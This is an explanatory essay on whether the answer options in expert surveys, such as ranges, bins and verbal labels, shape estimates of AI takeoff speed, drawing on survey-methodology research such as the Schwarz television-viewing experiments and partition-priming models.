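# Do Answer Options Shape Expert Estimates of AI Takeoff Speed?

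## Takeoff speed and the formats in which surveys ask about it

Takeoff speed is the rate at which artificial intelligence would advance after reaching roughly human level. In a fast takeoff, AI would go from human-level ability to something far beyond it within days or weeks. In a slow takeoff, this would take decades. The speed determines how long governments, companies and researchers would have to notice a problem and respond. Much of the evidence about it comes from surveys, in which AI researchers and forecasters type a number, tick a category or spread probabilities over a list of options. It is unclear how much their estimates depend on the answer format. No published experiment appears to have asked AI experts the same takeoff question with randomly assigned answer options, so any conclusion has to rely on related evidence.

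Expert estimates of takeoff speed have become more pressing in 2026 because AI already does a large share of the work of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the effort of AI agents in the company's research organisation at 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August, but warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such counts. METR, an outside evaluator, had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which might have settled more if Anthropic had not redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore still rely on expert judgement.

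### What "speed" can mean

Many survey questions on takeoff measure time from the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), including those in the surveys of AI researchers run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds, defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition concerns feasibility, not adoption, and excludes work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Machines that meet this definition already outperform people at every task it covers, so some of what other writers would call takeoff happens before the period these questions ask about.

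One measure of takeoff speed is the time from HLMI until AI is vastly better than humans at every profession. Another is the change in the overall rate of technological progress. The AI Impacts surveys ask, for example, about an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make progress more than ten times faster within five years. AI could be vastly superhuman for some time before technology in general moved ten times faster, because new drugs would still need trials and new factories would still need building.

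The speed-up of AI research is another separate measure, and people can estimate it before HLMI arrives. A worked example by Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows that one situation can still yield several numbers. Cotra starts from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have recently improved about twice as fast as before October 2025. (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.) In Cotra's model, capabilities are the product of training compute and software efficiency, so the growth rates of compute (*c*) and software (*s*) add up. If the total rate doubles and compute keeps growing as before, software must grow at 2*s* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times its old rate. Cotra puts that multiple at perhaps 2.5 to 3.

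Software ideas require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up. Cotra allows for a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which gives 4 to 9 times for labour. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, and after accounting for this Cotra arrives at about 10 times, but calls the number very uncertain. An expert who accepted every step could therefore answer "how much faster is AI making AI research?" with 2, 3 or 10.

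Definitions of takeoff speed use durations ranging from minutes to centuries. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes the three categories used by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate much of its vocabulary. These are slow takeoff (decades or centuries), moderate takeoff (months or years) and fast takeoff (minutes, hours or days). In *AI takeoff*, a page on the forum LessWrong, a "hard" takeoff may last minutes, days or months, so a takeoff of three months is hard there but moderate for Bostrom. A takeoff of three weeks has no obvious place in Bostrom's scheme, because it falls between his fast and moderate categories.

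Bostrom's simple model of the process, which *Superintelligence 6* summarises for a reading group, gives some idea of why opinions scatter so widely:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making an AI system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI does the improving, that effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. Experts who disagree about how recalcitrance will change can therefore give takeoff estimates that differ by years or decades.

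Even without the minutes and the centuries, the span from one day to 30 years is a factor of about 11,000. Anyone who writes a list of answers has to choose its range (the lowest and highest values on offer) and its spacing (how the options lie within that range), and a span this wide leaves a lot of room for choice. With six equal steps of five years, the first step covers everything from a day to five years, a factor of about 1,800, while the other five together cover a factor of six. Steps that each multiply the last by ten would instead put the boundaries at 10, 100, 1,000 (under three years) and 10,000 days (about 27 years), so the first three boundaries would all fall within the first five-year step.

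### The answer formats

Surveys can ask about takeoff in at least eight formats. The examples below are illustrations, though some follow the AI Impacts questions closely.

| Format | A takeoff question in that format |
| --- | --- |
| Open number | How many years after HLMI will AI be vastly better than humans at every profession? |
| Ordered categories | Will that take under 1 year, 1–5 years, 5–20 years, or more than 20? |
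| Verbal labels with percentage bands | Is a tenfold acceleration of technology within five years "unlikely (21–40%)", "about even chance (41–60%)", "likely (61–80%)", and so on? |
| Probabilities over bins | Divide 100% among under 1 year, 1–5 years, 5–20 years, and more than 20 years or never. |
| Fixed years | How likely is vastly superhuman AI within 2 years of HLMI? Within 30 years? |
| Fixed probabilities | After how many years does the chance of vastly superhuman AI reach 10%? 50%? 90%? |
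| Scenarios | Which story is closest to your view: one project leaps ahead in weeks, many projects advance over several years, or progress goes on much as now? |
| Odds | The chance of vastly superhuman AI within a week of HLMI is 1 in how many? |

The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats seem to measure the same belief. Let *F*(*t*) be a respondent's probability that AI has become vastly superhuman within *t* years of HLMI. In the fixed-years format, respondents are given *t* and estimate *F*(*t*), while in the fixed-probabilities format they are given a probability and estimate the *t* at which *F* reaches it. A perfectly consistent person would trace the same curve either way. Grace and colleagues rely on something like this consistency when they forecast the dates of AI milestones. Each respondent answers in one of the two formats and gives three pairs of year and probability.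 Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution (a flexible curve for waiting times) to each respondent's three points, then average the curves across respondents.

Two or three points leave much of a respondent's probability curve undetermined. Someone who gives 30% at 2 years and 70% at 30 years has a median between 2 and 30 years, and 4 years fits those answers as well as 25 does. Any more exact estimate of the median depends on the curve shape the analyst assumes.

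The same verbal label can stand for different probabilities in different questions. For the argument about a tenfold acceleration, the 2023 AI Impacts survey used a scale with five bands of about 20 percentage points each. In the same survey, a question on whether AI will be able to explain its decisions used "very unlikely" for anything below 10% and "unlikely" for 10–40%. A respondent who assigned a probability of 15% on both questions would choose the lowest category on the first and the second lowest on the other.

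The odds format is useful for small chances. An expert who gives a one-week takeoff a chance of 1 in 50,000 would have to write 0.002% on a percentage scale, and some people might enter 0 or 1 instead. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods describes a study that asked for risks in the form 1 in X, after showing respondents examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Because the study changed both the form of the answer and the examples people had just read, a difference in the replies could come from either.

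Questions that ask for a number avoid the choice of answer categories, but analysts still have to convert some answers into usable data. When respondents to the AI Impacts surveys typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, the analysts converted it. They replaced "never" with 100 million years in the 2023 data, and with the highest figure anyone else had given in the 2022 data. Grace and colleagues found that their results were insensitive to the upper bound, as expected for medians, whereas a mean would have been sensitive to it.

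### Recording limits, clarification and changed judgement

A question's format can affect a published estimate by limiting what the survey can record, clarifying what the question means, or changing the respondent's judgement. People tend to group all three under "framing effects", but they call for different remedies.

A recording limit can make the same belief look different in two surveys. Suppose an expert thinks AI will need nine months to get from HLMI to vastly superhuman ability, and the answer options don't influence her estimate. Survey A offers six five-year steps, from 0–5 years to 25–30 years. Survey B offers under a week, a week to a month, one to six months, six months to two years, two to ten years, and over ten years. She ticks the fastest option in survey A and the fourth fastest in survey B. If the analysts then replace each category with its midpoint, they record her estimate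 as two and a half years in survey A and fifteen months in survey B.

If a colleague of this expert expects three days, their estimates differ by a factor of about ninety, but both tick the same box in survey A and the published table shows agreement. Later analysis cannot recover the difference because the answers don't record it. Percentage bands also hide differences, though smaller ones. The median answer on the tenfold acceleration was "about even chance (41–60%)" in both 2022 and 2023, but the underlying median could have moved by as much as 19 points between the two rounds without leaving that band.

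A limit on what a survey can record can badly distort what readers learn about experts, even though it doesn't bias the experts themselves. This also affects current assessments of AI research. METR (2026), reviewing part of a risk report by Anthropic in May, judged that the company's survey on model use provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk". Its reasons included the granularity of the questions (how finely they distinguish between cases), the sample size, the framing and the general difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys.

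Clarification is more benign. Suppose a survey asks only "how long will takeoff last?" An expert may think that AI will become vastly superhuman in nine months and that technology as a whole will need twelve years to speed up tenfold. If the options run from days to months, she infers that the question is about AI systems and answers nine months, but if they run from years to decades, she infers that it is about technology as a whole and answers twelve years. Her answers differ by a factor of 16, yet both are honest. The question is at fault because it doesn't define "takeoff", so she has to infer the meaning from the options.

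The third effect is changed judgement. The expert understands the question in the same way under both lists, and both have room for her nine months, but after reading one of them she comes to think that two years is more likely. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, such as a pull towards the middle of the options offered. This is the only one of the three effects that is a bias in the respondent, and it is the hardest to isolate.

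Randomly assigning experts to the answer options from Survey A or Survey B can partly show how the options affect responses, because both lists have a boundary at ten years. If the lists differ only in what they can record, about the same share of experts should answer "more than ten years" in both, since coarse options cannot move anyone across a boundary that both lists contain. A gap larger than chance would allow means that the lists changed either how experts read the question or what they estimated. To tell which, a researcher has to find out what respondents took the question to mean. AI Impacts did some of this groundwork while developing its surveys by having test respondents talk aloud about what they thought the questions meant and how they arrived at an answer.

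An argument in the AI Impacts FAQ shows how easily a format's limits on what people can record are confused with its influence on their guesses. Critics worry that people who give AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction really mean something far smaller, and that being asked for a percentage steers them to whole numbers. The FAQ replies that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would then enter 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why they would enter 5. This seems right about rounding, which moves an answer only to a nearby value, but it doesn't address the possibility that a scale from 0 to 100 led the person to a larger guess in the first place. The FAQ has a different reply to that, which I think is better and also applies to takeoff questions. Even if another format reliably produced much lower numbers, someone would still have to show that those numbers were more accurate.

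## Why a list of answers could change an estimate

A list of answers limits what people can record, but psychologists have several explanations for how it could also change what they estimate. Respondents may treat the list as information, judge each duration by comparison with the others on the list, stay too close to a number they have just read, or begin by giving every option the same probability. More than one can happen at once. The differences matter because telling respondents that a computer picked the options at random should stop them from treating the list as information, but probably won't prevent the other effects.

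### Inference from the list

In conversation, people expect each other to be relevant and informative, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as a principle of cooperation. *Response Alternatives* (Schwarz and Hippler, 1990) applies this principle to surveys. A respondent can't ask the researcher much, but she can see which answers the researcher chose to offer. She assumes the researcher knew roughly how the answers would be distributed, so the middle options look typical and the end options look extreme. If she has no firm estimate of her own, she uses these cues to form one. The best-known demonstration concerns the hours people say they spend watching television.

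If this account is right, a list of answers should have the most influence on people who have little other information. Schwarz and Hippler report that the range of the options has more influence when people answer for someone else than when they answer for themselves. The influence disappears when people can refresh their memories, for instance by leafing through a programme guide. Nobody can look up how long a past AI takeoff lasted, so the options should influence answers to takeoff questions, except among experts who settled on a view before they opened the survey.

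Respondents also use the numbers on a scale to work out what its words mean. Schwarz and Hippler describe a survey that asked German adults how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale starting at "not at all successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a value from 0 to 5, but only 13% chose an equivalent value, from −5 to 0, when it ran from −5 to +5. People took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of success when it stood beside 0, and outright failure when it stood beside −5. The meaning of a label such as "slow takeoff" could likewise depend on whether the number beside it is two years or fifty.

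The spacing of a list can move the middle option a long way even if the ends stay put. Both of these lists run from one day to 10,000 days:

| Option | Equal steps | Steps that multiply by ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 1 day | 1 day |
| Second | about 7 years | 10 days |
| Middle | about 14 years | 100 days |
| Fourth | about 21 years | 1,000 days (2.7 years) |
| Longest | about 27 years | 10,000 days (27 years) |

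An expert who assumes the middle option is typical would infer from the list with equal steps that informed people expect a takeoff of about 14 years. From the list with multiplying steps, she would infer that they expect just over three months, which is shorter by a factor of 50. If her own rough guess was three years, she would raise it after seeing the first list and lower it after seeing the second.

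### Range-frequency theory

Allen Parducci, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied how people rate simple stimuli when the other stimuli around them change. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, describes a rating as a weighted average of two proportions: how far up the range the stimulus lies, and what share of the stimuli lie below it. *Theories of Contextual Judgement*, a set of research notes, writes this out as a formula. With *v* for the weight, it is:

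*J* = *vR* + (1 − *v*)*F*

*R* = (*s* − *s*min) / (*s*max − *s*min)

*F* = (*r* − 1) / (*N* − 1)

*J* is the judgement, which runs from 0 for the smallest stimulus to 1 for the largest. *R* depends on where the stimulus's size *s* falls between the smallest and largest present, and *F* depends on its rank *r* among the *N* stimuli. According to the notes, the weight is about 0.5 in experiments.

On the multiplying list, for example, 1,000 days lies a tenth of the way up the range (*R* = 0.10) but is the fourth of five options (*F* = 0.75). That makes *J* about 0.42, so 1,000 days should seem a little under medium length. On the equal-steps list, it would fall between the first two options. *R* is still 0.10, and interpolating the rank gives *F* = 0.10 too, so *J* is 0.10 and 1,000 days should seem very short.

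This theory describes how long a given duration seems, whereas experts in a survey report which duration they expect. It predicts a changed estimate only if the expert starts with an impression, say that takeoff will be of medium length, and then looks for a duration that fits. On the equal-steps list, that duration would be 14 years. On the multiplying list, *J* reaches 0.5 between the last two options, at about six years if *F* rises evenly between them. Her estimate would therefore fall by more than half, but far less than the middle option, which drops from 14 years to 100 days.

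If people perceive durations by ratio, so that going from one day to ten seems as big a jump as going from 1,000 days to 10,000, the figures change but the shift is in the same direction. Calculating *R* from logarithms then gives a medium duration of exactly 100 days on the multiplying list and about five years on the equal-steps list.

*How many calories were in those hamburgers again* cites reviews that provide good evidence for the theory, showing that both the range of the surrounding values and their density within it affect how people judge the length of lines or the price of products. It is less certain that five options printed under a question have the same effect. Experts who think about takeoff in numbers may also never form the vague impression that the argument depends on. The theory seems most relevant to questions with verbal answers. For example, an expert who firmly expects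 takeoff to last nine months could call that slow after reading a list of days and weeks, but fast after reading a list of decades.

### Anchoring

Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen pulls their later estimate toward it. In the usual experiment, people first decide whether a quantity is above or below a given figure and then estimate the quantity. Their estimates end up too close to the figure. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) points out that this happens even when the figure plainly carries no information. The idea that people infer something from the list of answers can't explain anchoring in those cases.

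Their model is one possible explanation for anchoring. In this model, people estimate by thinking of possible values one after another, and each value tends to be close to the last. The first few values are near the starting point, so someone who stops early gives an estimate that is still too close to it. Suppose a survey first asks an expert whether takeoff will last more or less than 30 years. She might think of a story in which it takes 20 years, then one in which it takes 12, and write down 12, although with more time she would have come down to 5. Starting from one week, the same expert might go up to a month, then to six months, and stop there. If the model is right, hurried respondents should show more anchoring than patient ones.

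When an expert sees a whole list of options, it is hard to say which number would be the anchor. Reversing the list changes which number she reads first but not the range or the middle option, so it should move her estimate if the first number is the anchor. Schwarz and Hippler note that order effects are rare on ordered scales such as "excellent" to "poor". This is slight evidence against a strong anchor in the first position, though such scales use words rather than quantities.

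Anchoring is probably a bigger worry when the question itself includes a figure. Fixed-years questions always do, and both "within 2 years" and "within 30 years" could act as anchors. An argument about progress becoming ten times faster within five years also includes figures. A duration mentioned on one page of a survey could still be on a respondent's mind when they answer a question on the next.

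### The ignorance prior

When respondents divide 100% among bins, the number of bins may matter as well as their position. According to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, the principle of insufficient reason gives each of *K* possible events a probability of 1/*K* when nothing is known about their likelihood. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) give the example of a competition with ten unknown candidates, each of whom gets a 1 in 10 chance. This starting value, called the ignorance prior, depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Sunday has a one in seven chance of being the hottest day of the week if they think of seven days, but one in two if they think only of "Sunday" and "not Sunday".

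Experts know something about the subject, so they shouldn't simply give each of the *K* options a probability of 1/*K*. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people typically start from these equal probabilities and adjust towards what they believe, but not far enough. They found that this bias shrinks as knowledge of the subject grows. They also argue that older explanations can't fully account for the bias. These include the ideas that listed events come to mind more easily, that the categories are ambiguous, and that respondents try to give researchers what they seem to want. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, treat the bias as part of a wider habit of spreading things evenly, which also appears when people divide money among investments.

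Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, combine the two ingredients in a linear model. In its simplest form, the probability that someone reports for one bin is:

reported probability = *w* × belief + (1 − *w*)/*K*

Here *w* is the weight on the person's own belief. At *w* = 1 the bins have no influence, and at *w* = 0 every bin gets the same probability.

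Suppose an expert believes there is a 20% chance of a takeoff in under one year, and *w* is 0.7. Survey A has four bins: under 1 year, 1–5 years, 5–20 years, and more than 20 years or never. She reports 0.7 × 20% + 30%/4, which is 14% + 7.5% = 21.5%. Survey B has five bins: under a month, 1–6 months, 6–12 months, 1–5 years, and more than 5 years or never. Three of these bins are below one year, and each adds 30%/5 = 6%, so her reports for them total 14% + 18% = 32%. Her belief is the same in both surveys, but the published chance of a takeoff within a year is about 50% higher in survey B.

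More generally, if an outcome covers *m* of the *K* bins, the reported probability differs from the expert's belief by (1 − *w*)(*m*/*K* − belief). The bins raise the reported probability of a fast takeoff only if fast takeoff's share of the bins is larger than the probability the expert gives it. In survey B, an expert who thinks takeoff within a year has a 60% chance would report 60%, and one who thinks it has an 80% chance would report 74%. A list with many short durations can thus raise the estimates of experts who doubt a fast takeoff and lower the estimates of those who are confident in one.

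Researchers could also use the formula to measure *w* in an experiment. If they assign experts to the two surveys at random, the average belief should be about the same in both groups. The average reports for "under a year" should then differ by (1 − *w*)(3/5 − 1/4), or 0.35(1 − *w*). A gap of 10.5 percentage points would mean *w* is 0.7, and the researchers could then calculate the average belief of 20%. This works only if *w* is the same for both lists.

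The value of 0.7 is an assumption, as nobody seems to have estimated *w* for AI experts. The closest published figures are for a related model in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025). In that model, people raise each belief to a power λ and rescale the results to add up to 100%. As with *w*, a λ of 1 means no distortion and a λ of 0 means equal probabilities. Suleymanov fitted the model to answers about the number of heads in ten coin tosses, and found a λ of about 0.69 for 308 Berkeley students and 0.23 for 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh.

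To apply these values to the takeoff example, suppose the expert's 20% consists of 4% for under a month and 8% for each of the next two bins, and that she gives 30% to 1–5 years, 30% to 5–20 years, and 20% to anything longer. With the students' λ, she would report 21.5% in survey A and 30% in survey B, close to the results of the linear model. With the food-court customers' λ, she would report 24% and 50%. The students' λ seems the better guide to AI researchers, but takeoff durations, unlike coin tosses, don't have known probabilities.

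Even for the students, no single λ fits every list. Suleymanov fitted λ separately for each way of dividing the coin results and got 0.05 for a list of three bins and 2.17 for a list of five. A value above 1 means that people exaggerated the differences between bins. Any correction that assumes a single λ is therefore rather unreliable.

The two models also differ on very small probabilities. Suppose an expert thinks a takeoff in under a month has a 1 in 50,000 chance. Under the linear model with *w* = 0.7, she would report about 6% in survey B, which is hard to believe of anyone who had thought about it. Under the other model, with λ = 0.69, she would report about 0.04%. The linear model may be a fair approximation for middling probabilities, but it shouldn't be used to correct or explain away experts' answers about takeoffs they consider nearly impossible.

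Zhu and colleagues derive a similar pull from their idea of mental sampling. Imagine that an expert thinks of *N* stories about how takeoff could go and counts how many fall in each bin. A single story would put 100% in one bin and nothing in the rest, so it is sensible to add a small constant α to every bin's count before turning the counts into probabilities. On average this reproduces the linear model, with *w* = *N*/(*N* + *K*α). The weight on belief therefore falls as bins are added, and someone who can think of more stories should rely less on the bins. With nine stories and α = 1, *w* is 0.69 for four bins and 0.64 for five, and the expert's average reports for a takeoff within a year become 21.5% and 34%.

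Support theory is a rival explanation that doesn't need a starting point of equal probabilities. In this theory, each description has some amount of support in a person's mind, and its reported probability is its share of the total. Splitting "under a year" into three bins may bring to mind separate stories of rapid progress overnight, over a few months and over most of a year, and their combined support can exceed that of the undivided bin. Researchers could test between the theories by including the same two bins on a shorter and a longer list and comparing the ratio of their reported probabilities. Under standard support theory, the ratio is the same on both lists. In the linear model with *w* = 0.7, beliefs of 30% and 10% produce a ratio of 2.0 with four bins and 2.3 with eight.

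### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts often agree on the direction of an effect. Adding short durations to a list should make estimates of takeoff shorter if respondents infer something from the middle option, if they judge durations by rank, or if they start from equal probabilities. An experiment that only compares two lists can therefore show that answer options matter without showing why. Other changes to the survey would separate the explanations better:

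| Change to the survey | Inference from the list | Range-frequency theory | Anchoring | Ignorance prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open reply instead of a list | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Remains if a number came earlier | Depends on how respondents divide the possibilities themselves |
| Respondents have strong prior knowledge | Weak or no effect | Verbal ratings still shift | Probably weaker | Weaker |
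| Respondents know the list is random | Effect disappears | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Same list in reverse order | No change | No change | May change | No change |

An open question removes the list, but other things can still influence the answer. If the question is whether takeoff will happen within a year, a respondent may think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start from 50%. In the linear model with *w* = 0.7, the expert who believes the probability is 20% would then report 29%, which is further from her belief than the 21.5% she reports with four bins. If each bin has its own yes-or-no question, the answers can also add up to more than 100%. Suleymanov recommends telling respondents explicitly that their probabilities must add up to 100%.

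Strong prior knowledge about takeoff is hard to define. An AI researcher knows a great deal about training models but may never have thought about the interval between HLMI and vastly superhuman AI. Knowledge of the field would then do little to protect the researcher's estimate from the influence of the answer options, because it doesn't supply an answer to the question. A forecaster who has already published a full probability distribution for takeoff speed should be much harder to influence, even if she knows less about machine learning.

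Telling respondents that the list is random would be the most informative test. Researchers could assign two lists at random and tell half of each group that a computer had chosen the options. If the difference between the lists vanished among those who were told, inference would be the likely explanation. If it persisted, one of the other accounts would have to explain it, unless respondents had overlooked the message or hadn't believed it. Most experiments on answer options don't include such a message, so critics can object that the participants were behaving sensibly.

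### When relying on the list is reasonable

It can be rational to learn from a list of answers if its author knows something about the question. The survey designer may have interviewed experts or seen answers from earlier rounds, and an uncertain respondent who ignored the list would then be ignoring evidence. Suppose her own estimate of takeoff is ten years, she expects to be off by a factor of about three, and she considers the middle option, one year, a guide to within a factor of ten. If she treats these as independent estimates on a logarithmic scale, she should weight them by the inverse squares of their errors, or about four to one in favor of her own. This gives a new estimate of 6.3 years, a rational reduction of more than a third.

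A list can also remind people of possibilities they had missed. Schwarz and Hippler cite a study by Schuman and Presser in which people mentioned job security as important 13% less often when they had to think of it themselves than when it was on a list. In *Framing Contingencies*, Ahn and Ergin (2007) present a formal model that gives extra weight to explicitly listed events. On one of their interpretations, people hadn't foreseen some of the events until they read them. If an expert has never considered a takeoff lasting only days, reading that option might give her a good reason to raise its probability above zero.

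Equal probabilities are harder to defend on these grounds. *How Many Alternatives?* (2009) points out that in many practical situations people can dispute whether a set of possibilities is right or complete. An even spread gives a takeoff within a year a 25% chance in survey A and 60% in survey B, and ignorance can't justify both figures. A respondent would be right to lean towards 1/*K* if she had reason to think the survey's designer had made the bins about equally likely, for example by using earlier answers to place the boundaries. But designers more often choose round numbers for the boundaries.

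Researchers who ask how much television people watch may have reliable figures, so a respondent who relies on their list of answers may give a more accurate estimate. Researchers who ask about AI takeoff have no past cases to count, though they can know what other people have guessed and which arguments those people find persuasive. Relying on their list brings a respondent closer to prevailing opinion, which may or may not make the estimate more accurate.

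Even when every respondent behaves reasonably, the survey's readers have a problem, because they want to know what experts believed before seeing the questionnaire. If a hundred experts each give the middle option a weight of one fifth, averaging their answers won't remove its influence, because all the answers shift in the same direction. Readers who treat the result as a hundred independent opinions will count the survey author's guess a hundred times. Schwarz and Hippler therefore urge researchers to pay close attention to the context they create, "unless we want to assess what we evoked in the first place".

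## Experiments that changed the range of answer options

### Television viewing on two lists

The psychologist Norbert Schwarz and three colleagues published the best-known experiment on the range of answer options in 1985, in *Response scales*. They asked 132 adults how many hours of television they watched per day. Everyone chose from six options, most of them half an hour wide, but half the people had a list of short viewing times and half had a list of long ones. Schwarz and Hippler reprint the results:

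| Low range | Share | High range | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to ½ hour | 7.4% | Up to 2½ hours | 62.5% |
| ½–1 hour | 17.7% | 2½–3 hours | 23.4% |
| 1–1½ hours | 26.5% | 3–3½ hours | 7.8% |
| 1½–2 hours | 14.7% | 3½–4 hours | 4.7% |
| 2–2½ hours | 17.7% | 4–4½ hours | 1.6% |
| More than 2½ hours | 16.2% | More than 4½ hours | 0.0% |

Both lists have a boundary at two and a half hours, so the shares of people above it should be comparable. Of the people given the high range, 37.5% chose an answer above that boundary, compared with 16.2% of those given the low range. These percentages imply 24 people out of 64 and 11 out of 68. With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be from 7 to 36 percentage points.

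Careless answers probably don't explain the whole gap. People who ticked a box at random would push the two groups apart, because five of the six options in the low range are below two and a half hours, but only one in the high range is. To produce the whole gap, though, about a third of all respondents would have had to tick at random, and at least 5% of the high-range group should then have landed in each box. Nobody chose the top box, and only one person chose the one below it. Most of those who went over two and a half hours went only slightly over, which looks more like people adjusting a rough estimate.

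The medians do not show the effect. The median is just under an hour and a half in the low-range group and below two and a half hours in the high-range group, so the two could be equal. Because surveys about AI often report medians, a comparison of two takeoff surveys could miss a range effect in the same way.

The options also influenced later answers. People who had used the low range said that television was more important in their leisure time. In a second experiment, with 79 employees, those who had used the low range were less satisfied with the variety of their leisure activities. *Response Scales as Frames of Reference* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1991) reports that West Germans watched about two hours a day on average, so an ordinary viewer would tick a box near the top of the low range and conclude that she watched more than most people. Similarly, an expert who has to tick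 the longest option for takeoff may decide that her view is unusual, which could affect how she later answers a question about how urgently governments should act.

The same paper reports that readers of a survey answer can make this mistake too. Students in Heidelberg saw that a stranger watched television for two to two and a half hours a day, and guessed how satisfied she was with her leisure activities. On an 11-point scale, their average guess was 5.3 when her answer options covered a high range and 3.9 when they covered a low one. The effect reversed among students who had first reported their own viewing, but the two groups happened to differ in how much television they watched, so this result is hard to interpret. Experienced doctors also judged patients' symptoms differently depending on the range. A reader of a takeoff survey might see "one to five years" as fast or slow depending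 on the other options.

### Replication

The television result has held up well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) retested 13 psychological effects with 36 groups of participants, 6,344 people in all. Twenty-five groups were in the United States and 11 in other countries, and some took part in laboratories and others online. For the television question, the difference between answers given under the two ranges had an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.49, compared with 0.50 in 1985. An effect of 0.5 is conventionally considered medium. About two thirds of the groups showed a significant effect on their own, and the results varied between groups no more than would be expected by chance.

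That is unusually close agreement for a small experiment from the 1980s. Klein and colleagues found no effect in two of their other tests, which concerned exposure to pictures of flags and money. FORRT's *Response Scales*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists Klein and colleagues' work as the only replication of the 1985 study. The atlas doesn't count a large Dutch experiment, which used the same television question and provides more evidence about when the effect occurs.

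### Habits that are easy or hard to recall

*Design of Web Questionnaires* (Toepoel, Vis and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in an online panel that represents the Dutch population. The 2,393 participants answered questions on four topics, using a low range of answer options, a high range or an open field for typing a number. The researchers chose topics that differed in how regular and memorable the behaviour was. They expected people to estimate regular, mundane activities and to recall rare, memorable ones.

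The table gives the share of people whose answers were above the boundary common to both ranges. The last column gives eta, a measure of association that is 0 if the choice of range made no difference and 1 if it fully determined which side of the boundary people chose.

| Question | Type of behaviour | Low range | Open field | High range | Eta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 2½ hours of television a day | Mundane, regular | 22.0% | 52.1% | 53.6% | 0.33 |
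| More than 17 birthday parties a year | Mundane, irregular | 25.6% | 39.4% | 44.6% | 0.20 |
| More than 9 visits to the hairdresser a year | Memorable, regular | 15.3% | 18.5% | 27.9% | 0.15 |
| More than 17 days of holiday a year | Memorable, irregular | 46.1% | 50.2% | 53.4% | 0.07 |

All four differences between the low and high ranges are statistically significant, and they range from 7 percentage points for holidays to 32 for television. The comparison between parties and holidays is especially useful because both questions used the same two lists of numbers. Switching lists moved 19% of people across the boundary for parties and 7% for holidays. A natural explanation is that people remember holidays better, but there was only one question of each type, so some other difference between the topics could be responsible.

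Toepoel and colleagues treat the open field as an unbiased benchmark because it shows people no numbers. By that standard, the low range badly distorted the answers about television, while the high range did not detectably distort them. They suggest that the high range happened to match how much people really watched. This explanation isn't entirely convincing, because about half the people who typed a number belonged in the lowest option of the high range. If respondents took the middle of that list as typical, it should have pulled their answers up. For hairdressers, by contrast, answers from the low range agreed with the open answers, and those from the high range were higher.

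Open answers may also contain errors. Someone who watches for about two and a half hours might round up to 3 and cross the boundary.

The effect also appeared among well-educated people. For television, eta was 0.29 among university graduates and 0.34 among people with only primary education, with no steady trend between them. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were still clearly affected, though somewhat less than others (0.29 against 0.39).

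### Estimates about other people

The finding that the range matters more when people answer for someone else comes from Schwarz and Bienias (1987), in *What mediates the impact of response alternatives on behavioral reports?*. In their first experiment, 142 students at the University of Illinois estimated weekly television viewing for themselves, a close friend or a typical undergraduate at their university. The low range ended at "more than 10 hours" and the high range started at "up to 10 hours". These are the shares who gave an estimate above ten hours:

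| Whose viewing | Low range | High range | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The respondent's own | 12% | 44% | 32 points |
| A close friend's | 14% | 51% | 37 points |
| A typical undergraduate's | 13% | 71% | 58 points |

Of these questions, the one about a typical undergraduate is the most like a question about takeoff. It has a factual answer that the students couldn't remember, so they had to estimate it from general impressions. About one in eight students given the low range thought that a typical undergraduate watched for more than ten hours, compared with seven in ten of those given the high range.

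The apparent growth from 32 to 58 points is less certain than the effect itself. Each group had only about 24 students, and the growth wasn't statistically significant. A second experiment asked 80 male students how many glasses of beer they or a friend usually drank in a bar. The range of options shifted answers about themselves by 15 percentage points and answers about a friend by 45, but the difference between these shifts wasn't significant either. The difference passed Schwarz and Bienias's threshold for significance only when they combined the two experiments, and then only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. It would have narrowly failed a two-sided test.

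A third experiment compared students who pay a lot of attention to their own behaviour and feelings with students who pay less. Changing the range shifted answers by 14 points in the attentive group and 38 points in the other. This supports the idea that people who know more about the answer rely less on the options, although the difference between the groups was again significant only on a one-sided test.

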